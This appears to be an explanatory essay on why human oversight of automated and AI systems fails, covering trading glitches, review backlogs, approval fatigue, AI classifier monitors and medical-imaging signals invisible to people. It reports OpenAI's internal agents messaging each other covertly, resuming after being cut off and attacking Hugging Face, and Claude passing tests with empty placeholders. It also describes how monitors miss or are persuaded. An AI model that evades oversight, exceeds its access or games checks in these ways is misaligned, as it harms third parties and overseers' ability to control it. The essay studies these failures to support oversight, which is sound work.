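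An automatic limit would have stopped the orders much faster. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account, but exceeding it didn't block any orders. By the end, the firm had about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, including both shares bought and shares sold short. If these positions had grown at a constant rate, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second. Knight lost about 7% of their value, and the same percentage of $2 million would have been about $140,000. This estimate is rough, because prices moved less at the beginning and the account also held legitimate trades, but it shows that a person could have prevented little further loss if the limit had worked.

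### Ten weeks at OpenAI

Even when people have weeks to respond, they may notice a problem without recognising how serious it is. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running internally attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. The dates below come mainly from *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on an OpenAI presentation.

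| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Mid-May | Agents begin to leave messages for one another on a shared internal system |
| 4 July | The agents' activity causes an outage, and OpenAI deletes the messages and fixes a security flaw |
| 8 July | Agents find another way to communicate |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was responsible |
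| 19 July | OpenAI identifies the agents' attack on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI learns that its agents also attacked Hugging Face |

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to trace it to its own agents. The final step came partly by luck, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials it had found during its investigation and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because they had been used in the attack.

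The agents had been communicating for about ten weeks by then. War on the Rocks, a defence and strategy website, points out that their messages had been visible inside OpenAI since May, but that the company didn't understand their significance until a security alert in July. The outage on 4 July was a second opportunity. OpenAI acted on it, but treated the messages and the flaw as the problem, and the agents were communicating again four days later.

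Hugging Face responded faster, ending the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. It could shut the attacker out without knowing who the attacker was, just as Knight could have disconnected its system without finding the faulty server. But Hugging Face could protect only its own systems. Stopping the agents themselves was something only OpenAI could do, and it needed to know that they were responsible.

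Two days is also slow compared with the agents, which took less than 13 hours to go from first gaining access to having administrator control of several groups of Hugging Face's computers. People had time to intervene before then, but only if they noticed the intrusion early and someone was available over a weekend.

In its technical report, OpenAI (2026) says that the safeguards on its released products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. If so, the company could have shortened the delay by also applying them to its research. But this is OpenAI's own judgement, made after it knew what to look for, and detecting a problem doesn't guarantee that someone will understand it. OpenAI also promises better alerts and a central team to respond to incidents, which should help with both detection and understanding.

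Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their work therefore does little to explain why nobody acted on the messages in May and June, when there was the most time to prevent the attack.

### When an automatic pause works

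People still have a role in oversight when a pause is automatic. They choose the conditions for stopping in advance, when they have time to think, and a machine applies them at its own speed. This works best if trouble shows up in something easy to measure, such as a price or the number of orders sent.

A threshold that is too sensitive will stop the system when nothing is wrong. Suppose an alarm has a probability p of being real, stopping in time would prevent a loss of L, and stopping needlessly costs C. Stopping is worthwhile on average if

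p > C / (L + C)

If a needless ten-minute stop had cost Knight $1 million, and a necessary one had saved it $100 million, it should have stopped whenever the chance of a real fault was above about 1%. For a car on a busy road, the harm from braking needlessly is much closer to the harm from failing to brake. Braking hard for a plastic bag can cause a rear-end crash, so the alarm has to be far more reliable. The Uber car in Tempe had a one-second delay before braking because its alarms weren't that reliable.

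The pause must also be long enough for people to do something useful. An advisory committee that reviewed the Flash Crash thought a five-second pause had worked well but might be too short if major news had caused the fall, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. Traders would then need time to find and understand the news as well as look at the price.

Regulators and exchanges chose a longer pause for individual shares. PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report* describes a trial rule that stopped trading for five minutes in any S&P 500 share whose price moved by 10% or more within five minutes. This gave people sixty times as long as the E-mini pause, but prevented legitimate trades during the halt. It also replaced some of the separate decisions to withdraw with a single halt for everyone.

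A good trigger for a similar halt would be harder to find for AI agents. A market has one price that everybody can see, whereas an agent that is misusing its access may look much like one that is doing its job. OpenAI's agents exchanged messages and caused an outage before they attacked Hugging Face. Either could have triggered a pause, but many harmless programs do the same things.

### Limits on speed and on total harm

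A rate limit reduces r in the formula for harm, which gives people more time without requiring them to respond faster. If people need a time T to stop a system, and the most harm they are willing to accept is H, the rate should be no higher than

r = H / T

Someone who needed 45 minutes to respond and could afford to lose $1 million would have to keep losses below about $22,000 a minute.

A rate limit also slows the system when it is working properly. The company behind the Flash Crash sale had made another large sale the previous year, using a mixture of manual trading and programs that took account of price and time as well as volume. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours that time, compared with 20 minutes on 6 May. The slower sale didn't cause a crash, although the market was also under less stress than on 6 May.

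A limit on the total can disrupt normal work much less. There was no reason for Knight's system to trade far more shares than its customers had ordered, so it could have compared outgoing orders with incoming ones and stopped when they didn't match. The SEC named this as one of the controls that Knight lacked, and it would have had almost no effect on normal business. An agent could have similar limits on how much money it spends, how many files it deletes or how many outside computers it contacts during a task.

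These limits must apply to all the agents together. If each of 1,200 agents is limited to ten actions a minute, the group can still take 12,000, which is too many for a person who can review only ten a minute. American rules already require brokers to limit risk across the whole firm, and Knight broke them partly because it had limits for some of its trading groups but no automatic limit for the firm.

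Neither kind of limit helps much when one action can do serious harm. A Patriot crew limited to one missile a day could still shoot down a friendly aircraft. A single stolen password can give an attacker access to thousands of records.

### Actions that people can undo

People don't have to prevent an action if they can reverse it afterward. After the Flash Crash, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 p.m. Investors who had sold shares for a penny got them back, but anyone who had sold at half the earlier price didn't.

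The rule that let exchanges cancel trades was meant to repair the damage, but it may also have contributed to it. Some firms told the regulators that they had worried during the crash that exchanges might cancel their trades. If a firm bought a share and immediately sold it, and only one of the two trades was cancelled, the firm would be left with a position it hadn't intended to hold. This was one of the risks that firms weighed when they decided whether to keep trading.

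Software companies often make actions reversible by keeping backups, or by delaying a deletion or a payment before it becomes final. The delay has to be longer than people take to notice and understand a mistake. A one-day delay would have given Knight plenty of time, but OpenAI needed nine days to trace the attack on Hugging Face. Delaying every action for nine days would make most agents useless, so this remedy suits the few actions that are dangerous but not urgent.

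Some harm can't be undone. A company can restore deleted files from a backup, but it can't make someone forget the contents of a file they have copied. Delaying an action so that people can review it doesn't always work either, because holding a defensive missile launch for an hour would make the missile useless.

### When stopping is dangerous

Designers often give a machine a safe default, a state it enters when it loses contact or can't decide what to do. A lift stops and holds its position, and a factory robot cuts power to its arm. These defaults work because nothing bad happens while the machine waits.

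Stopping is more dangerous when other people depend on the machine to keep going, and an aircraft can't stop in the air. A car that stops in a motorway lane puts its passengers and the drivers behind it at risk, so a safer default is to drive slowly to the hard shoulder. That requires working sensors and software, which the fault that caused the stop may have disabled.

The firms that withdrew during the Flash Crash had a default that was safe for them but not for the market. MacKenzie explains how older exchanges dealt with this problem. The official market makers on the New York Stock Exchange could see orders that other traders couldn't, and in return they had to keep trading during a large imbalance between buy and sell orders, using their own money. Many of the automated traders that replaced them had no such duty. Requiring them to keep trading would keep the market open but could also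 force a firm to trade on faulty data. In a separate incident in October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks mistakenly based its prices on test data, according to the SEC.

Holding fire protected friendly aircraft but could have let a missile kill the Patriot crew or the people they were defending. Nine of the 11 American Patriot engagements in that phase of the war hit ballistic missiles, so a rule against firing without a long human review might have caused more deaths than it prevented. A longer pause would have lowered the risk to friendly aircraft but raised the risk from missiles, whereas better identification would have lowered both.

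Stopping software agents is usually less dangerous, but it can still leave a job half done. An agent stopped while moving a hospital's records to a new system might leave some records in the old system and some in the new, with no doctor able to see both. Engineers can divide the move into small batches and check after each one that every patient's record is usable. This takes longer, but staff can stop the move between batches without losing access to anyone's record.

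## Can people review work that never stops?

Even if no action is urgent and people can reverse every action, someone has to find the mistakes. Agents that work day and night can produce more than anyone has time to read. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), includes oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures it examines.

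### A backlog of 48 changes an hour

Suppose a group of agents produces 60 changes an hour, and a reviewer takes five minutes to check one, or 12 an hour. With n reviewers, the backlog after t hours is

B = (60 − 12n) × t

A single reviewer falls behind by 48 changes an hour. After an eight-hour day, 384 changes are waiting, which would take the reviewer another 32 hours to clear. If the agents continue for the 16 hours before the reviewer returns, the backlog reaches 1,344.

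Five reviewers could keep up only if they never paused and the changes arrived evenly. If the changes come in bursts, reviewers are sometimes idle and can't recover that time later, so the backlog still tends to grow. Staffing five posts around the clock takes 21 people working forty-hour weeks, not counting holidays. Faster agents don't help, because review soon takes up most of the total time (Amdahl's law).

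Reviewers can instead check only some of the work. A reviewer with time to read only 20% of the changes, chosen at random, has an 80% chance of missing a single faulty one. If the reviewer also overlooks half the faults in the changes they do read, that chance rises to 90%.

Sampling works much better for faults that recur. If k changes contain the same fault and the reviewer always recognises it, the chance of finding at least one is

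P = 1 − 0.8ᵏ

If people review a random 20% of an agent's changes, the sample has a 49% chance of including at least one of three faulty changes and an 89% chance of including at least one of ten. Random sampling can therefore reveal that an agent keeps making the same mistake, but it will probably miss a single change that deletes a customer's records.

### Why reviewers approve things they shouldn't

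The calculations above assume that a reviewer checks the last change of the day as carefully as the first. Reviewers may not do this, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) adds that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own.

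In a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias (cited in Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*).

Repetition also makes people less careful. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, used to ask for permission before most commands unless the user changed the settings. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most of the commands are harmless. To find out whether they are, someone has to test how they respond to a harmful command.

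Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who thought they were in a general coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests.

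The 13.6% figure probably understates how careful developers are with their own work. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had no files or customers of their own to protect. Testers who reached 50 requests may also have differed from those who didn't, for instance by working faster. Even so, a drop from 17% to 5% is what we would expect if repeated approvals wear down attention. The pattern resembles the vigilance decrement, although these testers had to respond to every request instead of watching for a rare signal.

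Reviewers may also lose the skills they need, or never acquire them. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) on developers who were learning an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, which are skills that a reviewer of AI-written code needs. On average, they were not significantly faster. But the experiments studied people learning something new, so they don't show that experts lose skills they already have.

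In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem, which she called an irony of automation. When a machine does the routine work, the operator gets less practice, yet still has to take over in the rare cases the machine can't handle.

### A company that doubled its output

He, Agarwal and colleagues studied code review at a medium-sized software company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026). In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to shared code, and merging it makes the changes part of the program. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

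The company roughly reached its target after ten months. By then, about 90% of pull requests were labeled as AI-written. The first three rows below compare volumes with early 2025, and the rest show shares of all pull requests.

| Measure | Before | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| People acting as reviewers | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Pull requests per reviewer | 1 | 2.0 times as many |
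| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | 19% | 84% |

People did more reviewing in total, even though the percentages fell. If the share of pull requests with a human comment fell from 39% to 21% while volume rose to 3.1 times its original level, the number with a comment rose by about two-thirds. But the number that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, and roughly doubled the number they approved without comment.

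Despite this, the share of pull requests that developers merged stayed flat, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

Quality may have held up because AI reviewers and tests caught what people used to catch, or because the lost human reviews had caught little. Alternatively, faults may have increased without anyone noticing. A lenient reviewer merges a bad change as readily as a good one, and developers reverse a change only after someone finds a fault in it.

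The evidence fits the first interpretation for obvious faults. If the company had merged many changes that crashed its product, customers would have complained and developers would have reversed more of them. The evidence is much weaker for faults that take longer to appear, such as a security hole or code that is hard to modify. He and colleagues claim only that there was no sudden drop in quality, and they warn that the changes labelled as AI may be the safer ones. A better test would have experienced engineers examine a random sample of changes merged before and after the target, without knowing which were which.

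The speed of review isn't a reliable measure of scrutiny either. At this company, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same author. By contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster on average than people's, although those from four of the five agents drew more comments. It suggests that agents' changes may be smaller and more focused, which could explain the different results, because He and colleagues adjusted for size.

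### How developers supervise agents

Checking finished work is only one form of oversight. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly used agents at work and found four forms. The developers restricted what an agent could do before it started, agreed on a plan with it, watched it work, and reviewed the result. The first two can reduce the review needed later. For example, a reviewer doesn't have to look for mistakes in the payments system if the agent had no access to it.

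The developers also took shortcuts when they found the agents' code hard to review. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, or assumed that an agent would do what its plan described. Tests can show that a program works in the cases someone thought to check, but an agent can pass a badly chosen check without doing the job, as Claude did with its empty placeholders in the Bun port.

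These interviews show what some experienced users do, but not how common each habit is. Twelve of the 17 people interviewed worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers far more people in less depth. New users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

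Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. The higher interruption rate is some evidence that people are still paying attention. But if experienced users give Claude longer tasks, each turn gives them more chances to interrupt. People also often interrupted for reasons unrelated to safety, such as Claude being slow.

Most unattended runs were short, with a median turn of about 45 seconds. But the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. These figures cover only interactive sessions in early versions of a fast-changing product, so overnight runs are probably more common now.

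Some users have avoided the approval system altogether. By mid-2026, a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission requests, according to Anthropic. A company that relies on these requests may therefore have much less oversight than its managers think.

### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". As agents do more, people get less practice at the underlying work and pay less attention to each approval. If a developer trains a model on what users approve, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident, the model may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. Users would then find it even harder to notice mistakes.

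Mitchell and colleagues argue that adapting to agents is harder than learning not to trust every result from a search engine. In their view, a search engine's user has to judge each result, but an agent takes a series of actions and its user has to keep track of the whole plan. They also doubt that better explanations would be enough, because a tired reviewer may not read them and a wrong explanation can be persuasive.

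Parts of this argument have stronger evidence than the whole. Anthropic's experiment supports the claim about attention, and Shen and Tamkin's supports the claim that people learn less when AI does the work. Neither study followed reviewers for months to see whether approving agents' work made them less able to judge it. The training loop is plausible but hypothetical, and a company could break it by training on whether the work turned out to be correct instead of whether a user approved it.

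### Reviewing the riskiest work first

People who can't check everything can still check what matters most. Anthropic used Claude to classify nearly a million actions taken through its programming interface, and estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a reviewer who handles 12 actions an hour could approve every irreversible action from a group of agents taking 1,500 actions an hour.

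This only works if something can reliably recognise dangerous actions, and whether an action is dangerous often depends on what the user meant. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are separate versions of a project's code. The agent deleted branches from the shared server, but the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. The same command would have been harmless if the user had asked the agent to delete the branches on the server.

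A reversible action can also do lasting harm if nobody reverses it. A change that rounds prices wrongly is easy to undo, but only if someone notices the wrong prices. Reviewers therefore need to check a random sample of apparently safe work, which would also show whether the system for sorting actions by risk was missing anything.

Another option is to ask for fewer, larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to take single actions. The gap suggests that people think about a decision when it is worth their time, though they may also just disagree with plans more often. Someone still has to check that the agent followed the approved plan.

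### Reasons first and planted errors

Mitchell and colleagues recommend asking reviewers to record their own view before they see the agent's answer. Someone reviewing a loan application, for instance, would write down a decision and a reason, then compare them with the agent's. This prevents the agent's answer from influencing the reviewer's and leaves a record of how often the two differ.

However, this method makes reviews slower. If writing down a view adds three minutes to a five-minute review, a reviewer's capacity falls from 12 changes an hour to 7.5, and keeping up with 60 changes an hour takes eight people instead of five. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that people dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. The method makes most sense for a small number of important decisions.

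A company can check whether review is working by planting faults in its agents' output. Suppose it plants 50 and reviewers find 30. The reviewers catch about 60% of faults, give or take roughly 14 percentage points. If they also found six real faults, there were probably about ten in total, so about four remain. This calculation assumes that the planted faults are as hard to find as the real ones, which is difficult to arrange. The company also has to remove every planted fault before the work goes into use.

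A manager could use the same results to decide who needs a break or a different task. Mitchell and colleagues suggest both, but they warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may start working to improve their scores.

### Auditing what people understand

Bodkin and colleagues propose directly testing people's understanding at AI companies, where models now write most of the code used to develop their successors. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research and question the people responsible for it, much as examiners question a doctoral student. Those people would have to explain, without using AI, how the work was designed, what it does and how it fails. If they couldn't, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until they could.

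Auditors wouldn't need to examine everything to find a widespread problem. If a fraction f of projects would fail, the number of random audits needed to find at least one failure with probability D is

n = ln(1 − D) / ln(1 − f)

For a 99% chance of finding a failure, the auditors need 17 audits if 25% of projects would fail, 44 if 10% would, 90 if 5% would, and 459 if only 1% would. Bodkin and colleagues accept that when failures are rare, auditors must rely on warning signs instead of random selection.

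Nobody has yet shown that these audits work, and a team that fully understands its code can still overlook a fault in it. The audits may be more useful for their effect on developers who aren't audited. Developers who know they may be questioned about work they approved have a reason to read it first, as the 1996 experiment on accountability suggests. The audits would slow the work down, so a company competing with faster rivals might not adopt them voluntarily.

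### AI systems that review other AI systems

An automated reviewer can match the agents' pace because a company can run as many copies as it needs. In August 2026, Anthropic made automated review the default for many Claude Code users. Another AI model, called a classifier, now checks actions that could do harm and blocks those it flags as dangerous. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the tool goes back to asking the user for approval.

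In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, compared with 13.6% for the testers, and its performance didn't decline during long sessions. It did slightly worse on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted, missing 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could easily be anywhere from 8% to 30%. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. A stricter version missed 6.6% of the real cases but blocked about 20 times as many harmless actions.

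Automated review of finished code has produced more mixed results. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of its own pull requests with substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced a team of AI reviewers. More comments don't necessarily mean that reviewers found more faults, so the share of known bugs caught is a more useful measure. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic estimated that automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. That would be a substantial improvement, since all these bugs had passed the checks in use at the time, but about two-thirds would still have been missed.

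All of these figures come from a company that sells the product. Apollo Research, an independent AI safety organisation, tested the classifier with artificial attacks. After Anthropic used some of the results to improve the classifier, its miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

### Do the reviewers miss the same things?

A second reviewer is most useful if it catches what the first one misses. If each of two reviewers misses a fraction m of faults, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the fraction that both miss is

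m² + ρm(1 − m)

If two reviewers each miss 17% of problems and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss only 3%. With a correlation of 0.5, both miss 10%, and with perfect correlation the second reviewer catches nothing the first missed. Two copies of the same model may well make similar mistakes because they have the same training. Giving them different instructions may help, but using different models or an ordinary test is more likely to.

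In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and people caught six of those. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, so the commands it missed seem to have been harder for people too. Adding human approval would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

This doesn't show how often two AI reviewers miss the same fault. Researchers could measure that by giving both the same set of planted faults and counting how many neither finds.

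A reviewer can also fail because the agent persuades it. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it that a dangerous action is safe. When the developers included the explanations and the results of the agent's actions, the classifier did worse. In most of the misses they examined, it had detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. A person who knows what they asked for is well placed to correct such mistakes if they are still paying attention.

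Anthropic still advises users to review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. Automated review makes this more practical by leaving people with fewer actions to check.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to Mitchell and colleagues, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, stay alert to automation bias, and intervene, override the system or disregard its output. They must also be able to understand what the system can and can't do, although Bodkin and colleagues point out that the law doesn't specify how well they must understand this.

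These duties don't apply yet. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

Many agents may never have to meet the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A system counts as high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its intended use falls within one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. An agent that helps a court assess evidence could qualify, but one that writes code for an online shop probably wouldn't. Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that the Act's approach to oversight suits agents poorly, because people build agents to work with little human involvement.

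Even where Article 14 applies, a person who is able to intervene may not have time to do so. A company could provide clear explanations, training and a stop button, then assign one person to oversee 60 decisions an hour. Regulators could address this by asking companies to show how many decisions each overseer handles and what share of planted errors they catch.

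## Can people check judgements based on signals they cannot perceive?

A reviewer who can't perceive the evidence for a judgement can't confirm that judgement by looking, even with plenty of time. Sometimes the signal is outside the range of human senses, as when radar detects a car through fog. In other cases, an ordinary picture contains the signal, but in a pattern that no person can see.

People can't see X-rays, but a detector turns them into a greyscale picture that radiologists have learned to read, so a doctor can check a program that reports a broken rib. A program can also predict a patient's self-reported race from the same picture, but radiologists can hardly do this at all. A better display wouldn't help them, because they already have the same picture as the program.

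### Sex from a photograph of the retina

Eye doctors photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to look for disease. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained neural networks on photographs from 284,335 patients and tested them on two other groups, of 12,026 and 999 people. In both groups, the networks distinguished men from women with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.97. This means that, given photographs from a random man and a random woman, the networks would correctly tell which was which about 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

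The networks also estimated age with an average error of 3.3 years in the larger group, compared with 7.1 years for always guessing the average age. They were much worse at recognising smokers, with an AUC of 0.71.

Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) reported in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* that their system predicted sex from retinal photographs with an AUC of 0.93, although clinicians knew of no features that would distinguish the sexes. On photographs from another source, the system was right 78.6% of the time.

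Researchers have since explained part of the pattern. According to *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, a simple statistical model reached an AUC of about 0.78 in young adults using known measurements, such as the angles of blood vessels. Women's retinas had higher green and blue intensities and a more oval optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. But *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, published in 2026, still describes the features behind the networks' predictions as elusive.

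### Race from X-rays

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained neural networks to predict whether patients had identified themselves as Asian, Black or White. They treated race as a social category, not a biological one. They used chest X-rays from about 209,000 patients in three American collections, and smaller sets of other scans. The networks reached AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99 on new patients from the collection they had trained on, and 0.91 to 0.98 on the other two.

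The researchers then tested possible explanations by degrading the images, or by giving simpler models only the patients' medical details.

| Information given to the model | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Original chest X-ray | 0.97–0.99 |
| X-ray with its brightest parts, such as bone, dimmed | About 0.95 |
| X-ray with added noise | 0.74–0.80 |
| Blurred X-ray | 0.64–0.72 |
| Age, sex, diseases and body build, with no image | 0.64–0.65 |
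| Body-mass index alone | 0.55 |

Noise and blur made the networks much less accurate at recognising race, but the researchers added them only to the test images, so a network trained on degraded images might have done better. When they both trained and tested networks on images that kept only fine texture, the networks still recognised race in images so degraded that the radiologists on the team couldn't tell they were X-rays.

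The information is also spread across the whole image. In *Reading Race*, an earlier version of the study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) divided each X-ray into nine squares. Networks reached an AUC of 0.90 or 0.91 whichever square the researchers blanked out, and 0.87 or 0.88 with only one square from the top row. A radiologist checking the prediction would have no particular place to look.

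### What gives a patient's race away?

Gichoya and colleagues couldn't find the cause. They doubted it was the way staff take X-rays, because the networks worked across hospitals and also when all the images came from one hospital or one type of machine.

Later research attributes more of AI's ability to predict race from chest x-rays to how the images are taken. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) found that technical settings affect these predictions, and that correcting for them made models less likely to miss disease in underserved groups. One such setting is the direction of the beam, which went from front to back in 76% of White patients' images and 69% of Black patients' in a dataset described in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023). A program that used only beam direction would distinguish the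 two groups with an AUC of about 0.54, so direction can be only one of many small clues.

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RadDiff*, also attribute the predictions to how staff took the images rather than to anatomy. They used an AI system that compares two large sets of X-rays and describes the differences in words. This is weak evidence about the cause, because the system's top description fully or partly matched the correct answer in only about half of its benchmark tests. The system is better suited to suggesting explanations for people to test.

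*The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites a study in which a model recognised race from the number of pixels at each brightness, without their positions. Exposure settings or differences in body tissue could produce such a pattern.

The cause may also depend on the type of scan. *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, a 2025 study of heart MRI scans, found that models relied mainly on areas outside the heart. Cropping the images tightly around the heart reduced accuracy almost to chance. In heart ultrasound, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that race predictions were less accurate and didn't carry over well to another hospital.

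### Do models use race when they diagnose?

A diagnostic model may contain information about race without using it. To measure how much, researchers freeze the model and train only a new final layer to predict race. Banerjee and colleagues got an AUC of 0.86 for identifying Black patients from a model trained to detect disease. Sutariya and Petersen got only 0.64 across four racial groups, with X-rays from the same Boston collection. They used only frontal images and randomly rotated and flipped them during training, which may have removed many of the clues to race.

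Gichoya and colleagues thought models appeared to use race, but their study didn't measure new differences in diagnosis. Sutariya and Petersen cite later work in which the gaps between racial groups tended to disappear after researchers adjusted for age, sex and the mix of diseases.

*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on the other side. It compared the model CheXzero with three radiologists on 666 X-rays. The model was about as good as the radiologists at finding disease overall, but its gap in missed diagnoses between Black and White patients was larger. If some groups' X-rays were simply harder to read, the radiologists should have had a similar gap.

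However, only about 5% of the images in the full collection come from Black patients. If the test set had the same share, it included about 36 X-rays from Black patients, too few to measure the gap precisely. In a separate test on 480 X-rays, the radiologists did barely better than chance at identifying race, while the AUC for identifying Black patients from CheXzero's internal data was 0.78.

MIT News (2024) reports that the models best at predicting demographics also have the largest gaps in accuracy between groups. We would expect this if models used race as a shortcut, but a third factor could cause both. *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* (2025) tested the idea more directly by training Alzheimer's classifiers on deliberately unbalanced sets of brain scans. The classifiers learned shortcuts based on race and sex, but the experiment can't show how often this happens with ordinary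 training data.

### What a reviewer can't do

Banerjee and colleagues concluded that human oversight is "of limited use" against this problem. If a model misdiagnosed Black patients because of their race, a radiologist looking at the same X-rays couldn't tell that race was the reason. The radiologist might notice individual mistakes, but each would look like an ordinary missed diagnosis.

Machines can also be misled by signals that people don't notice, and a reviewer can't tell these spurious clues from real ones. According to *AI pitfalls and what not to do*, some models that seemed to detect pneumonia had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. Knowing the hospital helps predict pneumonia if one hospital treats far more pneumonia patients than another. A doctor who checked such a model might agree with most of its diagnoses, and would discover the problem only when the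 model failed somewhere else.

People can also make the opposite mistake and reject a signal because nobody can see it. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* describes networks that used knee X-rays to predict how much pain patients felt, including pain that standard readings had left unexplained. A doctor who saw nothing wrong with such a knee might dismiss a correct prediction.

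Suppose a model flags 100 patients and is right about 80 of them. A reviewer who can't see the pattern rejects 30, and is equally likely to reject a correct detection or a mistake. On average, the reviewer throws out 24 correct detections and 6 mistakes. Of the 70 that remain, 56 are correct, which is still 80%. The review has not made the model's output more reliable, and 24 patients have lost a correct diagnosis.

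### Turning heat into colours

When a signal lies outside the human senses, a machine can convert it into something people can see. Suppose an electrician points a thermal camera at a fuse box. The camera measures the infrared radiation reaching each pixel and converts it into a temperature. It then colours the image on a scale from dark blue at the coldest point, say 20 °C, to white at the hottest, say 80 °C. A loose connection at 70 °C shows up as a yellow spot, which the electrician can find in seconds.

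The colours don't stand for fixed temperatures, however. If a soldering iron at 300 °C comes into view, the camera stretches its scale and the loose connection turns blue, although it is as hot as before. The wider scale also hides small differences between the other fuses. The choice of colours can exaggerate differences too, as two patches on either side of a boundary between green and yellow may look very different when they are almost equally warm.

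The conversion to temperature can also go wrong with shiny metal, which mostly reflects its surroundings. If a surface emits a fraction ε of what a perfect emitter would, and the camera assumes it is perfect, the displayed temperature is roughly

T(displayed) = (εT⁴ + (1 − ε)Tₛ⁴)^(1/4)

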